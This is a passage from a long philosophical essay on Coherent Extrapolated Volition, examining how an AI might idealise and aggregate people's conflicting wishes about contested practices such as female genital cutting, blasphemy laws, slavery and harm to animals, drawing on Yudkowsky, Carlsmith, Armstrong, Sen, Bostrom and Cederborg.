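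A reader commenting on *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's survey of objections to theories of this kind, quotes a related point by the philosopher David Enoch. We put fresh batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Someone who thinks idealised attitudes create value rather than detect it therefore needs another reason to prefer one way of idealising to another.

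Such a reason is hard to find, because many things can change what a person values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hasn't read it may consider it brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had helped him see more clearly. It is therefore unclear whether his idealised self should read the book.

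Even full information doesn't tell people how to settle conflicts between the things they want for their own sake, and the order in which they receive it may affect the result. A fully informed person would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. This being says the patterns are a bit like happiness, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this version of himself has seen something precious or gone mad.

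Yudkowsky's partial answer is to trust incomprehensible advice less when it tells people to do something than when it warns them against something. If our distant selves would probably hugely value cheesecake for no reason we can follow, he thinks we shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake but probably should stop people from destroying it.

Another option is to let each person's present views decide how to idealise him. Isaac could tell the AI to start with his character. But he may have no settled opinion about procedures, and he could be as wrong about them as about anything else. Defenders of this option would also have to explain why his wishes about himself should override his other desires, for example why his wish to be more devout should be allowed to extinguish his pity for his neighbour.

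If the AI instead asks which procedure an idealised Isaac would choose, it must first idealise him, which already requires a procedure. Carlsmith compares this to voting on the best voting system while insisting that the vote itself use the best system. Requiring the resulting person to approve of the procedure doesn't help much, because a brainwashed person may well approve of the brainwashing. Both Isaacs would pass this test, since the one who opposes the law is glad that he learned the facts before growing more devout, and the one who supports it is glad that he didn't.

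Carlsmith also considers adding more checks. For example, ten copies of him could think for a thousand years, with ten more copies approving each step. But he wonders why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, and finds no natural place to stop.

He allows that this may matter less than it seems. His possible idealised selves might disagree about a great deal and still agree that he shouldn't spend his life torturing cats. Similarly, the order of reflection may matter for some contested practices and not for others. If people punish blasphemy only because they think it causes drought, almost any order should end the practice, as long as they take in the facts at some point. The order is more likely to matter where people's ideals affect how they treat evidence, or where they could come to value a custom for its own sake, both of which are common with religion and loyalty to one's people.

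Carlsmith concludes that a person must in the end choose which idealised self to listen to, if any. Yudkowsky is more relaxed, writing that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and that this is fine if people end up somewhere nice to live. He adds that the programmers' choices may shape humanity's future, but so may a bird singing outside their window. The comparison rightly shows that some influence is unavoidable. But unlike the bird, programmers who knew about Isaac would know that they were deciding the blasphemy question when they chose the order.

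### Can one person judge a practice from inside and outside?

Suppose an adviser has to tell a young woman whether she would be better off in a village that practices female genital cutting or in a city where nobody does. Theories of well-being based on informed desires propose an adviser who knows exactly what both lives are like. The philosopher David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this approach is unworkable.

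In Gwern's account of the argument, an adviser who only reads about the two lives may miss something that people can learn only by living them. If she lives them one after the other and remembers the first, she doesn't live the second as a native does. A village woman may feel that she belongs partly because she has never seriously imagined another life, and nobody who remembers twenty years in the city can feel that kind of belonging. Murphy (1999) reports Sobel's view that the limits these theories remove help shape how we value things.

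The remaining option is amnesia, where the adviser lives each life without remembering the other and gets both memories back at the end. She thought the cutting an honour in the village and an injury in the city. She now needs a standard for weighing these judgments, and it will probably come from one life or the other. Her verdict might even depend on which memory came back last.

The philosopher Connie Rosati attacks the same ideal. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), she describes it as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in all the standpoints a person might have in her possible lives. Gwern reports that she thinks such full information is incoherent. Loeb (1995) objects to a weaker version that limits the adviser to the science of the person's own day, because what is good for people would then vary implausibly with the century they live in.

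Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never be wrong. An adviser who is allowed some error can compare lives roughly, much as people compare flavours of ice cream. A commenter adds that some pairs of lives may have no definite ranking, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. People who move between cultures compare them, and we can learn a lot from their comparisons even though none of them has been a lifelong native of both.

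These replies work for many ordinary comparisons. An adviser doesn't need to live both lives to know that cutting can cause dangerous bleeding. The replies help less when the two standpoints disagree about whether the practice is an honour or an injury, because that disagreement is more than a small measurement error. The adviser may have to say that the answer depends on the standpoint. CEV could accept this and treat the woman's wish as unpredictable, but then it would have no firm wish of hers about cutting to act on.

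Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self has any authority over the actual person. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu takes her objection to be that the theory identifies people with their current motives, although they may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu answers that we can count those ideals among their motives. CEV already does something like this when it extrapolates what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. It therefore avoids much of this objection, but only by including the step that divided the two Isaacs.

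### Each step looks fine

In *CEV*, Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the AI should look for agreement before it extrapolates, not afterwards. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, because everyday life limits how far they can act on their beliefs. But they would give wildly different answers if asked to design the universe. Choosing what sort of people to become is closer to designing a universe, so Armstrong expects extrapolation to make people disagree more.

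The order matters for contested practices such as eating meat. If the AI looked for agreement first, it would find that most people want to eat meat and carry that wish into the extrapolation. If it extrapolated each person first, many might give up meat before it looked for agreement. Under the first order, the wish could still change later, but it would start with an advantage only because it is common today. Slavery would have had a similar advantage wherever most people accepted it. Armstrong's order makes agreement easier to find, but it gives today's majority more influence over the result, and CEV is meant to discover where that majority is wrong.

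The commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replies that people disagree so much about ideal worlds because they think about them in the abstract. He says much of the disagreement should disappear if the AI models them living in particular situations. Asked whether this had always been the plan, he says he hadn't formulated the issue at the time and is still unsure how to weigh people's stated decisions against their urges.

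Armstrong's other objection, in *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), is a story in which he wants to be more altruistic and each improved version of him extends the previous version's concern a little further. He decides to care equally about all sentient creatures. Because the line between sentient and non-sentient creatures is blurred, he then extends his concern to all living things, and later to things that aren't alive. The seventh Armstrong values objects and beings of every kind and dislikes the destruction of any of them. The first Armstrong wanted to be kinder, and would hardly have asked to become someone who feels obligations to inanimate objects.

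The story works because each version can approve of the next without the first approving of the last. Yudkowsky joined the discussion and imagined showing the AI this sequence as an example of what CEV shouldn't do. The AI accepts the example, then asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. In another commenter's continuation, the programmer says he isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little cleverer. The AI then asks him for the rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

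Commenters proposed rules anyway. One rule would let the original Armstrong hear the case for each revision and refuse it if he wished. Another would have the AI predict where a change will eventually lead and block it if the present person objects to the outcome. The commenter who suggested the second rule acknowledged that a committed racist would never accept a version of himself who wasn't racist. He suggested allowing perhaps two or three steps between a person and his extrapolated self, and letting that self change the limit. This seems a sensible precaution, but the number is arbitrary, and whether three steps are enough to end someone's racism depends on how large the steps are.

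The first Armstrong's horror isn't a reliable guide either. It reminded one commenter of an eighteenth-century white man who refuses black people their rights because women would be next to get them. The man correctly sees where the reasoning leads and rejects it for that reason. The commenter therefore thinks Armstrong should object to a particular step in the reasoning, not just to its conclusion. He can probably find a faulty step here, since a blurred line between sentient and non-sentient creatures doesn't imply that rocks matter as much as people.

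Armstrong also suggests looking at how many end points the process has. If ten trillion starting points led to a thousand end points, he would suspect that the process, rather than people's original values, was producing the results. A commenter replied that good methods often take many starting points to a few answers. If nearly everyone ended up opposing blasphemy laws, that might be because the arguments against them are good, or because the AI always presents those arguments first. According to another comment on *Mahatma Armstrong*, hearing a hundred heart-warming stories might make someone care more about others, while a hundred stories of betrayal might have the opposite effect. To distinguish these explanations, the AI would have to vary the order in which it presents material and see whether people still reached the same conclusion.

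### Small steps and open questions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defends a modest form of idealisation that proceeds in small steps rather than jumping straight to a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. He would first fix the most obvious problems, such as the threat of extinction or the need to compete with other people, then let the slightly better-placed people who resulted decide what to do next. The people who took each step would approve the next one.

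This avoids handing the decision to a stranger, because the people choosing at each step are much like the people they replace. It doesn't entirely avoid Armstrong's objection, since his seven selves also proceeded by small approved steps. Christiano doesn't claim that it does. He thinks the method loses much of its value once people have dealt with the most urgent problems, and that even the early steps involve value judgments. In a group, these steps can also change who has power. If the first step made Isaac's town safe and prosperous, its clergy might gain influence, or its young people might leave for university, and the town's next decision about the law could depend on which happened.

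Yudkowsky's safeguard is to have the AI work out the answer in more than one way, measure how much the results vary, and leave people's options open where they don't converge. If the uncertainty becomes too great, the AI must leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. In Isaac's case, the AI would try both orders. They lead to different answers about blasphemy, so his extrapolated wish has a lot of spread, and the AI shouldn't treat either answer as his real one.

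That is much better than relying on a single order. But the AI can't try every order, and someone has to decide which ones are reasonable enough to include. An order that began with a month of religious chanting might look like manipulation to an atheist and like preparation to Isaac. The rule also reduces the influence of people whose wishes vary with the order. If Isaac's views on blasphemy depend on the order but an atheist's don't, the AI will count the atheist's wish more heavily, although the atheist may be no wiser. His ideals may just happen not to affect how he handles this evidence.

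### Would the believers still agree afterwards?

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers suggests that opponents could agree on a procedure even if they agree on nothing else. The programmers ask what advice would stop even an atheist American Jew from ruining the future of Islam if he were building a superintelligence. They then follow that advice themselves, which leads them to extrapolation.

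Both sides fear their own errors, but each also expects a wiser humanity to agree with it. Suppose the programmers think there is a 90% chance extrapolated humanity will be Muslim, and Yudkowsky thinks there is a 90% chance it won't. The two outcomes can't both happen, but these probabilities add up to 180%, so at least one side is far too confident. That overconfidence may be a large part of why they agree.

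As Yudkowsky describes it, the al-Qaeda programmers' agreement depends partly on their not seeing the predicted outcome. He discusses having someone inspect that outcome before the programmers let the AI act on it, but he plainly doesn't expect these programmers to take bad news well. He says he doesn't want them to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists", and he would sternly advise them against checking. He would rather they imagined Islam triumphant and were not tempted to meddle.

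People accept other procedures without knowing who will win. A man who loses a lawsuit may think the judge was wrong and still pay, and a party that loses an election usually leaves office. But the party can run again in a few years, while the programmers may not get another chance and think people's souls are at stake. Their fear of error gives them some reason to accept an unwelcome result, because the result might show that they were wrong about Islam. But it might also show that they designed the procedure badly, which a sincere believer would probably find easier to accept.

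Path dependence makes his suspicion more reasonable. Suppose he learns that humanity abandons Islam if the AI starts with facts and keeps it if the AI starts with people's ideals of character. He could still believe in extrapolating everyone's wishes but say that the AI did it in the wrong order. Yudkowsky could make the same complaint if the results were reversed. Yudkowsky would allow programmers who dislike an outcome about three attempts, because he thinks repeating the process until it produces the outcome they want is gerrymandering. With only two orders to choose from, three attempts would let either side get the outcome it wanted.

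## What happens when extrapolated wishes about a practice still conflict?

Suppose the AI has extrapolated everyone's wishes, in more than one order, and found that people still disagree about the genital cutting of girls. Some mothers want it to continue, many doctors want it to stop everywhere, and modelling further reflection doesn't bring them closer. Whatever the AI does next, including nothing, will suit one side better than the other.

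Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that coherence grows as more people actively share a wish and shrinks as more people actively oppose it. It also grows when people back the wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, while muddled opposition counts for less. Coherence is therefore not a simple majority vote. In his example, 10% of humanity with a strong, clear preference might counter 60% with a minor, muddled one.

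Yudkowsky uses the word "influence" for what the AI does about a coherent wish. The AI needs fairly little agreement to prevent a narrow range of futures, but much more to steer humanity into one particular future. This is a sensible precaution against misreading people, because a society that the AI wrongly leaves alone can usually still change course. But it doesn't protect a girl whose family has her genitals cut in the meantime.

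Yudkowsky soon moved most of these rules to the lasting arrangement. He reasoned that if people had to compromise on everything, they would also have to compromise on how to stop compromising, and might never get far from whatever the programmers first wrote. He wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. The worry is reasonable, but under his solution, the rules that protect a determined 10% might not apply when humanity chooses what replaces CEV, which is the decision that matters most to that minority.

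### A worked example

Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, so the one here is only an illustration. Let the weight of a group's wish be

$$\text{weight} = \text{number of people} \times \text{strength} \times \text{clarity}$$

where clarity runs from 0 for a hopeless muddle to 1 for a perfectly clear wish. Out of 100 people, 60 favour a practice, 10 oppose it and 30 don't care. Suppose the AI prevents a practice if the net weight against it is at least 20, and requires it if the net weight in favour is at least 50.

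| Case | Weight in favour | Weight against | Net | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters are lukewarm and muddled, opponents strong and clear | 60 × 1 × 0.3 = 18 | 10 × 5 × 0.9 = 45 | 27 against | Prevents the practice |
| Opponents care less | 60 × 1 × 0.3 = 18 | 10 × 3 × 0.9 = 27 | 9 against | Leaves it alone |
| Opponents care less and supporters become clear | 60 × 1 × 0.9 = 54 | 10 × 3 × 0.9 = 27 | 27 in favour | Leaves it alone |
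| Supporters are clear and nobody objects | 60 × 1 × 0.9 = 54 | 0 | 54 in favour | Requires it |

A net weight of 27 is enough to stop the practice but not to impose it. The result also depends on how strongly the opponents feel. If everything else stays as in the first case, the AI prevents the practice when their strength of feeling is above about 4.2 and leaves it alone when it is lower. Yudkowsky imagines the AI being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. Knowing the proportion that precisely wouldn't help much here if the AI could only place the opponents' strength between 3 and 5.

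It is also unclear what units to use for the strength of a wish. A man who feels strongly about everything would get more say on cutting than a calm neighbour who cares about it just as much relative to her other concerns. One remedy is to give everyone the same total weight to divide among issues, so that a person who puts more on cutting has less left for blasphemy or meat.

The calculation also gives the minority more power than Yudkowsky's example clearly supports. He says the 10% might "counter" the 60%, which may only mean that the AI would not act on the majority's wish. He defines coherence as strong agreement between many people, and 10% of people may not count as many. On this reading, a determined minority could stop the AI from promoting a practice but could not get the AI to ban it.

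### Two requests for prevention

Opponents of cutting ask the AI to stop the practice, while the mothers who want it ask the AI to stop others from interfering with their families. Both sides are asking it to prevent something, so both can claim the lower threshold for prevention. American slaveholders made the same kind of request as the mothers when they told northerners to leave their property alone.

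If the net weight against cutting is 27, the outcome can depend on how a ban is described. A ban described as preventing an injury requires a net weight of 20, so the opponents of cutting win. If the same ban is described as making every family raise its daughters in one particular way, it requires 50, so the mothers can continue the practice.

Yudkowsky would have the AI consider how narrow a range of futures it would be ruling out or steering towards, but this test doesn't settle the conflict. Futures in which nobody cuts a girl could differ in every other respect, so a ban hardly seems to steer humanity into a narrow range. The mothers could make the same argument about futures in which nobody overrides a family's choice. To compare the two ranges, the AI would need a way to measure them, and the result would depend on which details it treated as important.

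The AI could instead treat whatever would happen without it as the default. Changing a practice would then require more agreement than keeping it. But this favours every established custom, and in 1800 it would have favoured slavery. Another default is each person's body as it is, so that cutting a girl counts as doing something to her and leaving her uncut does not. Many people would find this more attractive, but it is still a moral position, and the rural Mayans who judged causing a harm no worse than failing to prevent it might not accept it.

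People's extrapolated wishes could in principle also settle the default. But people who disagree about cutting have reason to disagree about the default too, since each side does better under a different one.

### Prohibition, toleration or living apart

The AI would prohibit a practice only if net opposition reached the threshold and the AI regarded a ban as prevention. A ban need not involve police. In the lasting arrangement Yudkowsky sketched, the AI would set a few simple background rules that work like laws of nature, and would not manage the details of anyone's life. One such rule might make it impossible to injure somebody who resists. People could plan around a rule like that more easily than around an official's decisions, but those who still wanted the practice could not disobey it.

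Toleration can come about in two ways. If neither side reaches a threshold for action, the AI does nothing and the custom continues by default, though this toleration would end if opinion shifted far enough against the custom. People might also agree that nobody should overrule another community's customs, even if many of them hated some of those customs. The AI would then have a coherent wish to act on, and it could protect the practice from opponents who tried to stop it by force.

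On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers two people who ask for juice when the AI can bring only one kind. He says it should look for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, it should find a kind that one likes and the other doesn't mind, using something like a coin toss to decide who wins. This works because the loser still gets a tolerable drink. But a doctor who thinks cutting seriously injures a child would find no version of the practice tolerable, except perhaps a ceremony that draws no blood.

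Separate communities would let people live under the customs they prefer. People would need somewhere to live, protection from one another and a real chance to leave. This arrangement is fairly promising for blasphemy, since people could mock religion where believers don't have to listen, but it would not satisfy a believer who thinks mockery offends God wherever it happens. It can't accommodate slavery, because people who can leave whenever they like aren't really slaves. A right to leave would also not protect a girl who is too young to use it.

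The AI could go further and give each person their own wish. Yudkowsky thinks this might make sense as the final arrangement but not as the starting point. People who decide together can choose to live separately, but if the AI separates them at the start, they cannot later decide together to change the rules about who counts as an individual or how individuals may affect one another, so the programmers must get those rules right the first time. The same argument applies to dividing the world into communities at the start, because somebody would have to decide where a mixed family belonged.

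### Wishes about how other people live

Most wishes about contested practices concern other people's lives. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences from external ones. BLTC Research's *Preference* gives his definitions: people's personal preferences are about what they themselves do or get, and their external preferences are about what others do or get. Dworkin argued that only personal preferences should count when deciding who gets which goods and opportunities, because counting both gives some people's interests double weight.

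Ten families might want a village hall for one festival while ten others want it for a rival festival on the same day. Five neighbours, who won't attend either festival, want the first one to be held because they despise the second group. If the council counts those five, the second group loses because of what others think of its members, even though as many families wanted to use the hall for its festival as for the other. A believer who wants nobody to read a blasphemous book is in a similar position to the five neighbours. She isn't asking for anything for herself, and if her wish is ignored, she can still choose what she reads.

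But many decent wishes are external too. Michael Winger, a New York lawyer, made this point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, asking how Dworkin could support welfare programmes or charity, which depend on people's wishes for others. A northern abolitionist's wish to free other people was also external, while a planter's wish to own slaves was arguably personal, since it concerned what he himself would get. Counting only personal preferences would have excluded the abolitionist's wish, though it need not have favoured the planter, because enslaved people had the strongest personal preferences of all.

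In the case of cutting, the filter removes nearly everyone's wishes. The doctor's wish is about other people's daughters, and the mother's is about her daughter's body. If the AI ignored both, it would have only the girl's wish left to consider, and she may be too young to have formed one.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi bases social decisions on people's true preferences, meaning those they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. This is close to extrapolation, but he then excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survive these improvements. In his view, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but social decisions should exclude his malicious preferences. Harsanyi's rule keeps the abolitionist's wish and rejects the wish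 of anyone who wants blasphemers to suffer because he enjoys their suffering. It has less effect on people who defend contested practices sincerely and without malice, such as the mother.

Yudkowsky considers and rejects a version of CEV that extrapolates compassion but not hatred. He says that deciding compassion is good and hatred is bad is a human judgment, and that CEV should extrapolate people's ability to make such judgments instead of building in one person's answer. The AI would therefore leave out a malicious wish only if the person who held it wanted it left out, as Fred would with his hatred of Steve. Harsanyi would exclude the wish whatever that person thought, which gives potential victims more protection.

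Respecting people's control over their own lives can also conflict with doing what everyone wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in 1970, and his result is known as the liberal paradox. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, mention a man, Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. Suppose that the book mocks religion, that only one copy exists, and that Mr A is devout. He would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than let it corrupt Ms B. She would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy even more the thought of Mr A having to read it. Their rankings are:

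- Mr A: nobody reads it, then A reads it, then B reads it.
- Ms B: A reads it, then B reads it, then nobody reads it.

If each person decides about his or her own reading, Mr A's choice makes "nobody" better than "A reads it", and Ms B's choice makes "B reads it" better than "nobody". But both of them prefer A reading it to B reading it. Every option is now worse than one of the others:

$$\text{nobody} \succ \text{A reads} \succ \text{B reads} \succ \text{nobody}$$

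Mr A and Ms B agree that he should read the book and she should not. An AI that acted on this agreement would give a devout man a book he doesn't want and take it from a woman who does. Sen and Williams therefore question Pareto optimality, the principle that an outcome is defective if some people could do better by their own preferences without anyone doing worse. They suggest that rights may make Mr A's desire about Ms B's reading less important.

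CEV might avoid the paradox, because people can exclude some of their own desires from their volition. Mr A might decide on reflection that Ms B's reading is none of his business, and she might be ashamed of wanting to annoy him. Their wishes would then concern only themselves, and the cycle would disappear. In the same volume, the economist James Mirrlees similarly suggests that we might ignore A's unhappiness if he could simply decide not to be unhappy about what B reads. But Mr A may think a good man should protect his neighbour from sin, and if reflection makes him surer of this, the paradox remains.

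### Rights and majorities

Nothing in CEV guarantees that the winning side will treat the losing side decently. One questioner, Christian Rovner, is uncomfortable with the idea that 80% of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20% from the process, or to make them grow into the same sort of people as the 80%. Yudkowsky agrees this is a real possibility.

Yudkowsky explains why he won't use a bill of rights to rule out some outcomes in advance. He argues that the AI can learn that a right is inalienable only from the people who believe in it. If most of extrapolated humanity doesn't share the belief, enforcing the right would give a minority power over everyone else. Rovner answers that he wants power only over himself. Yudkowsky replies that guaranteeing this would already decide, on humanity's behalf, that people should live as separate individuals. He says he once held that view, to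 the point of ruling out even the smallest touch without consent, but is no longer sure.

Elsewhere Yudkowsky seems less strict. He says there are things he would refuse to help people do "even with coherent volitions", and he thinks it proper for a CEV to refuse too. He calls this one person's opinion and proposes no rule to enforce it. His remaining safeguards are the off switch and a single judge he calls the Last Judge.

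Yudkowsky's own test, whether opponents could accept the advice from each other, may support at least one right. He and the al-Qaeda programmers each have reason to fear ending up in the minority, so both could accept a rule that no majority may remove people from the extrapolation. That rule wouldn't write either side's view of blasphemy or women into the AI. Yudkowsky warns that adding any such rule complicates the design and might exclude something sensible that nobody had thought of. That is a good reason to keep the list of rights very short, but not obviously a reason to leave out a rule that protects the procedure itself.

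On Arbital he returns to this danger, which he calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90% of people, even when the AI has extrapolated them properly, would happily legalise owning artificial people as slaves, as long as they were the owners, and would enjoy their power so much that even a passionate minority could not outweigh them. The AI's builders would then have little reason to hand the future to this majority. They could not justify doing so on grounds of fairness, because it would be unfair to the slaves, and they could not regard the majority's judgment as wiser than their own.

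As a fallback, he proposes that the AI extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, giving more weight to those who contributed more. The contributors' extrapolated selves vote on the result for everyone, but may only accept or reject it. The AI removes any thought of what they might gain by rejecting it, so that they judge only whether it is too horrible to allow.

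If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would not extrapolate other people's wishes or care about their welfare. The contributors vote once more, and if they still say no, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky sees a kind of poetic justice in ignoring the part of a person that would have ignored everybody else's wishes.

The fallback gives the project's contributors a vote that nobody else has, although Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He limits this power by not letting them edit the result. If the result permitted female genital cutting, for example, they could not remove that permission and accept the rest. They would have to decide whether the practice was bad enough to reject the whole future.

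The filter is also aimed at indifference, and supporters of a contested practice are often far from indifferent. Even a slaveholder might pass if he believed that slavery was good for the people he owned, though it is hard to see how he could still believe this if he knew what their lives were like. The fallback could therefore prevent a future of casual cruelty without resolving most of today's moral disputes.

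### Delegates and threats

Yudkowsky's other hope for minorities is that they could bargain. He borrows the idea from Nick Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty* (2009), which considers a single person unsure which moral theory is true. Bostrom imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates make deals and then vote. If someone is 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in utilitarianism, the parliament will mostly tell her to act in her own interest, but the utilitarian delegates might trade away their influence on every other issue to get some of her income donated.

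With ordinary voting, a bloc of 51% would have no reason to make such a deal. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide and that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but because the delegates believe in the lottery, even a large majority tries to win over a small minority with concessions.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the model with an example in which Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% of her confidence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to an absolute ban on pork. The 40 delegates for the first view are the largest group, and they favour the pie because Kira would enjoy it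 most. But the other 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten of them also strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, although few delegates like it best.

In the version for CEV, the delegates represent extrapolated people instead of theories. On Arbital, Yudkowsky expects this to help a small group that cares intensely about one issue, such as protecting animals. Delegates for people who oppose cutting could offer support on other matters in return for a ban. The mothers' delegates could make offers too, so whether cutting is banned might depend on what else each side cared about. Some people will think a child's body should not be part of any such deal.

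*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a serious flaw in the lottery. Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the others offer them something they prefer. Because the other delegates believe those few votes might win, they agree to a lesser punishment for nearly everyone, which then wins by a large majority.

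Yudkowsky's own figures, in a note he added to Arbital in 2023, show how this works. Let a good future be worth 1 to an ordinary person, an empty one 0, and hell −100. If 1% of people want hell for everyone but themselves, the lottery is worth

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

to everybody else. This is slightly worse than nothing, so their delegates would do better to give the fanatics the entire future. If hell were worth −1,000, the lottery would be worth −9.01, and the delegates would accept a good deal of actual suffering to avoid it. Cederborg points out that a clever enough AI can always think of a worse hell, so there is no limit to how bad the "lesser" punishment might be.

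The fanatics aren't bluffing, so a rule against empty threats would not help. Extrapolation might change most of them, but the argument holds if even a few remain cruel. Yudkowsky accepted the objection as more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. But removing the lottery brings back the original difficulty. Cederborg notes that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

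Cederborg suggests restricting which wishes count. A wish about a person, Steve, would count only if it showed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approved of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics would fail both tests, so their delegates would have nothing to threaten with. The rule improves on Dworkin's because it keeps benevolent wishes about other people, including the abolitionist's. But the programmers would have to write this value in, which Yudkowsky forbids. He thinks some such protection is worth having even if the result no longer counts as doing what the group wants, because without it individuals have no real say over which wishes about them the AI adopts.

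His rule settles less about cutting than it first seems to. The mother and the doctor both care about the girl's well-being, so both their wishes count unless the AI already has a view about which of them is right about what is good for her. They would still have to bargain, and the outcome would depend on what happens if they fail to agree. If families then carry on as before, the mother already has what she wants, so the doctor must offer her something to give up the practice. The mother must make the offer instead if nobody may injure a child until everyone agrees.

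## Who counts when a practice affects children, animals or future people?

The mother and the doctor can bargain over cutting because the AI extrapolates the wishes of both. Everyone whose wishes it extrapolates belongs to the extrapolation base, which in CEV is all humans now alive. The base excludes a hen in a battery cage and a girl who will be born next year. It includes the mother's daughter, but if she is still a baby, the AI has to extrapolate the wishes of someone who has no opinion about cutting.

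The choice of base matters a great deal here because those harmed by a contested practice often have little or no say in it. For example, enslaved people in the United States could not vote, but a CEV run in 1860 would have counted everyone, including the enslaved people of South Carolina, who outnumbered its free people. CEV therefore removes one of the exclusions on which slavery depended, but only for humans alive when the AI runs it.

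### Why only living humans?

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives several reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation base. People who think mammals matter morally could be wrong, and including mammals from the start could make that mistake permanent. If humans would come to care about mammals after enough thought, extrapolated humans will protect them anyway. He also argues that caring about an animal's welfare doesn't commit anyone to letting it help run the world. Nobody knows what a pig would want if it knew more and thought faster, and Yudkowsky imagines extrapolated animals outvoting humans and choosing to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.

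He notices that these arguments would justify too much. The AI's builders could also be wrong to include the rest of humanity, whose extrapolated wishes might include something horrific. By the same reasoning, the builders should extrapolate only their own wishes and let their wiser selves decide whether to include anyone else.

He therefore relies on a more political argument. People will fight over a superintelligence if they think someone is using it to take over the world, and an equal share for everyone alive is a simple rule they might all accept. Economists call such an obvious point of agreement a Schelling point. Pigs don't fund the project, can't block it and won't be angry about being excluded, so the rule can prevent conflict without including them.

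The dead can't object either. Yudkowsky grants that their wishes would be much less alien than an animal's, and that some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the project. But the living can decide to include them later. Including them could matter a lot, since around 100 billion people have probably lived and died, most of them before anyone campaigned to abolish slavery. Yudkowsky also says that many intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe might have wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose larvae eat other insects alive.

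But Yudkowsky includes babies and uncontacted tribes, who can't fund or block the project either. He says that ignoring powerless people who are alive would be unkind, that they will live in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replies that if it is unfair to exclude powerless humans, it is also unfair to exclude powerless animals. He adds that if people long ago had drawn the line by whom it seemed natural to include, they would have left out many powerless humans.

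This objection is serious because Yudkowsky designed the proposal so that even the ancient Greeks could have used it safely. A Greek looking for a boundary that nobody with power would fight over might well have included only free men.

### Can a small group protect animals?

Yudkowsky thinks that vegans don't need to seize control of CEV to make sure it protects animals. He argues that even a small group that strongly opposes hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because the strength of a wish counts. If 5% of people oppose it and everyone else wants it to continue, the 5% win if they care, on average, more than 19 times as much as the others.

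The argument assumes that most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists. This is plausible for meat. A commenter on Brian Tomasik's essay *CEV: a utilitarian critique* points out that people value eating hamburgers, not the suffering involved in making them. A powerful AI could provide the hamburgers without the suffering, so the majority would give up almost nothing.

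The assumption is weaker where harming the animal is part of what people want. A hunter may want to kill a real deer, and a believer who thinks God commands the sacrifice of a sheep won't accept an imitation. Tomasik worries most about wild nature, where many animals starve or are eaten alive. He quotes the environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger, who thinks respecting nature includes respecting its "painful killings". According to Tomasik, hundreds of organisations work to preserve nature and almost none to reduce the suffering in it. The majority may care about preserving nature as strongly as the minority cares about reducing that suffering.

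Even when vegans win protection for animals, they use up some of their influence and have less left for everything else. Yudkowsky considers this fair, because programmers have no particular reason to favour a vegan who wants animals protected automatically over a neighbour who doesn't. That may be fair between the vegan and her neighbour, but it treats the animals' safety as something the vegan wants for herself, like a bigger garden.

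### Protection that depends on sympathy

Tomasik is a utilitarian who cares above all about reducing suffering. People often asked him why, if wild animal suffering is so bad, CEV wouldn't discover this and act on it. He answered that humanity's values differ from his. Some people want to spread life through the universe no matter how much suffering results, and he expects some of these wishes to survive reflection. He compares this to abortion, on which people still disagree after long and careful thought.

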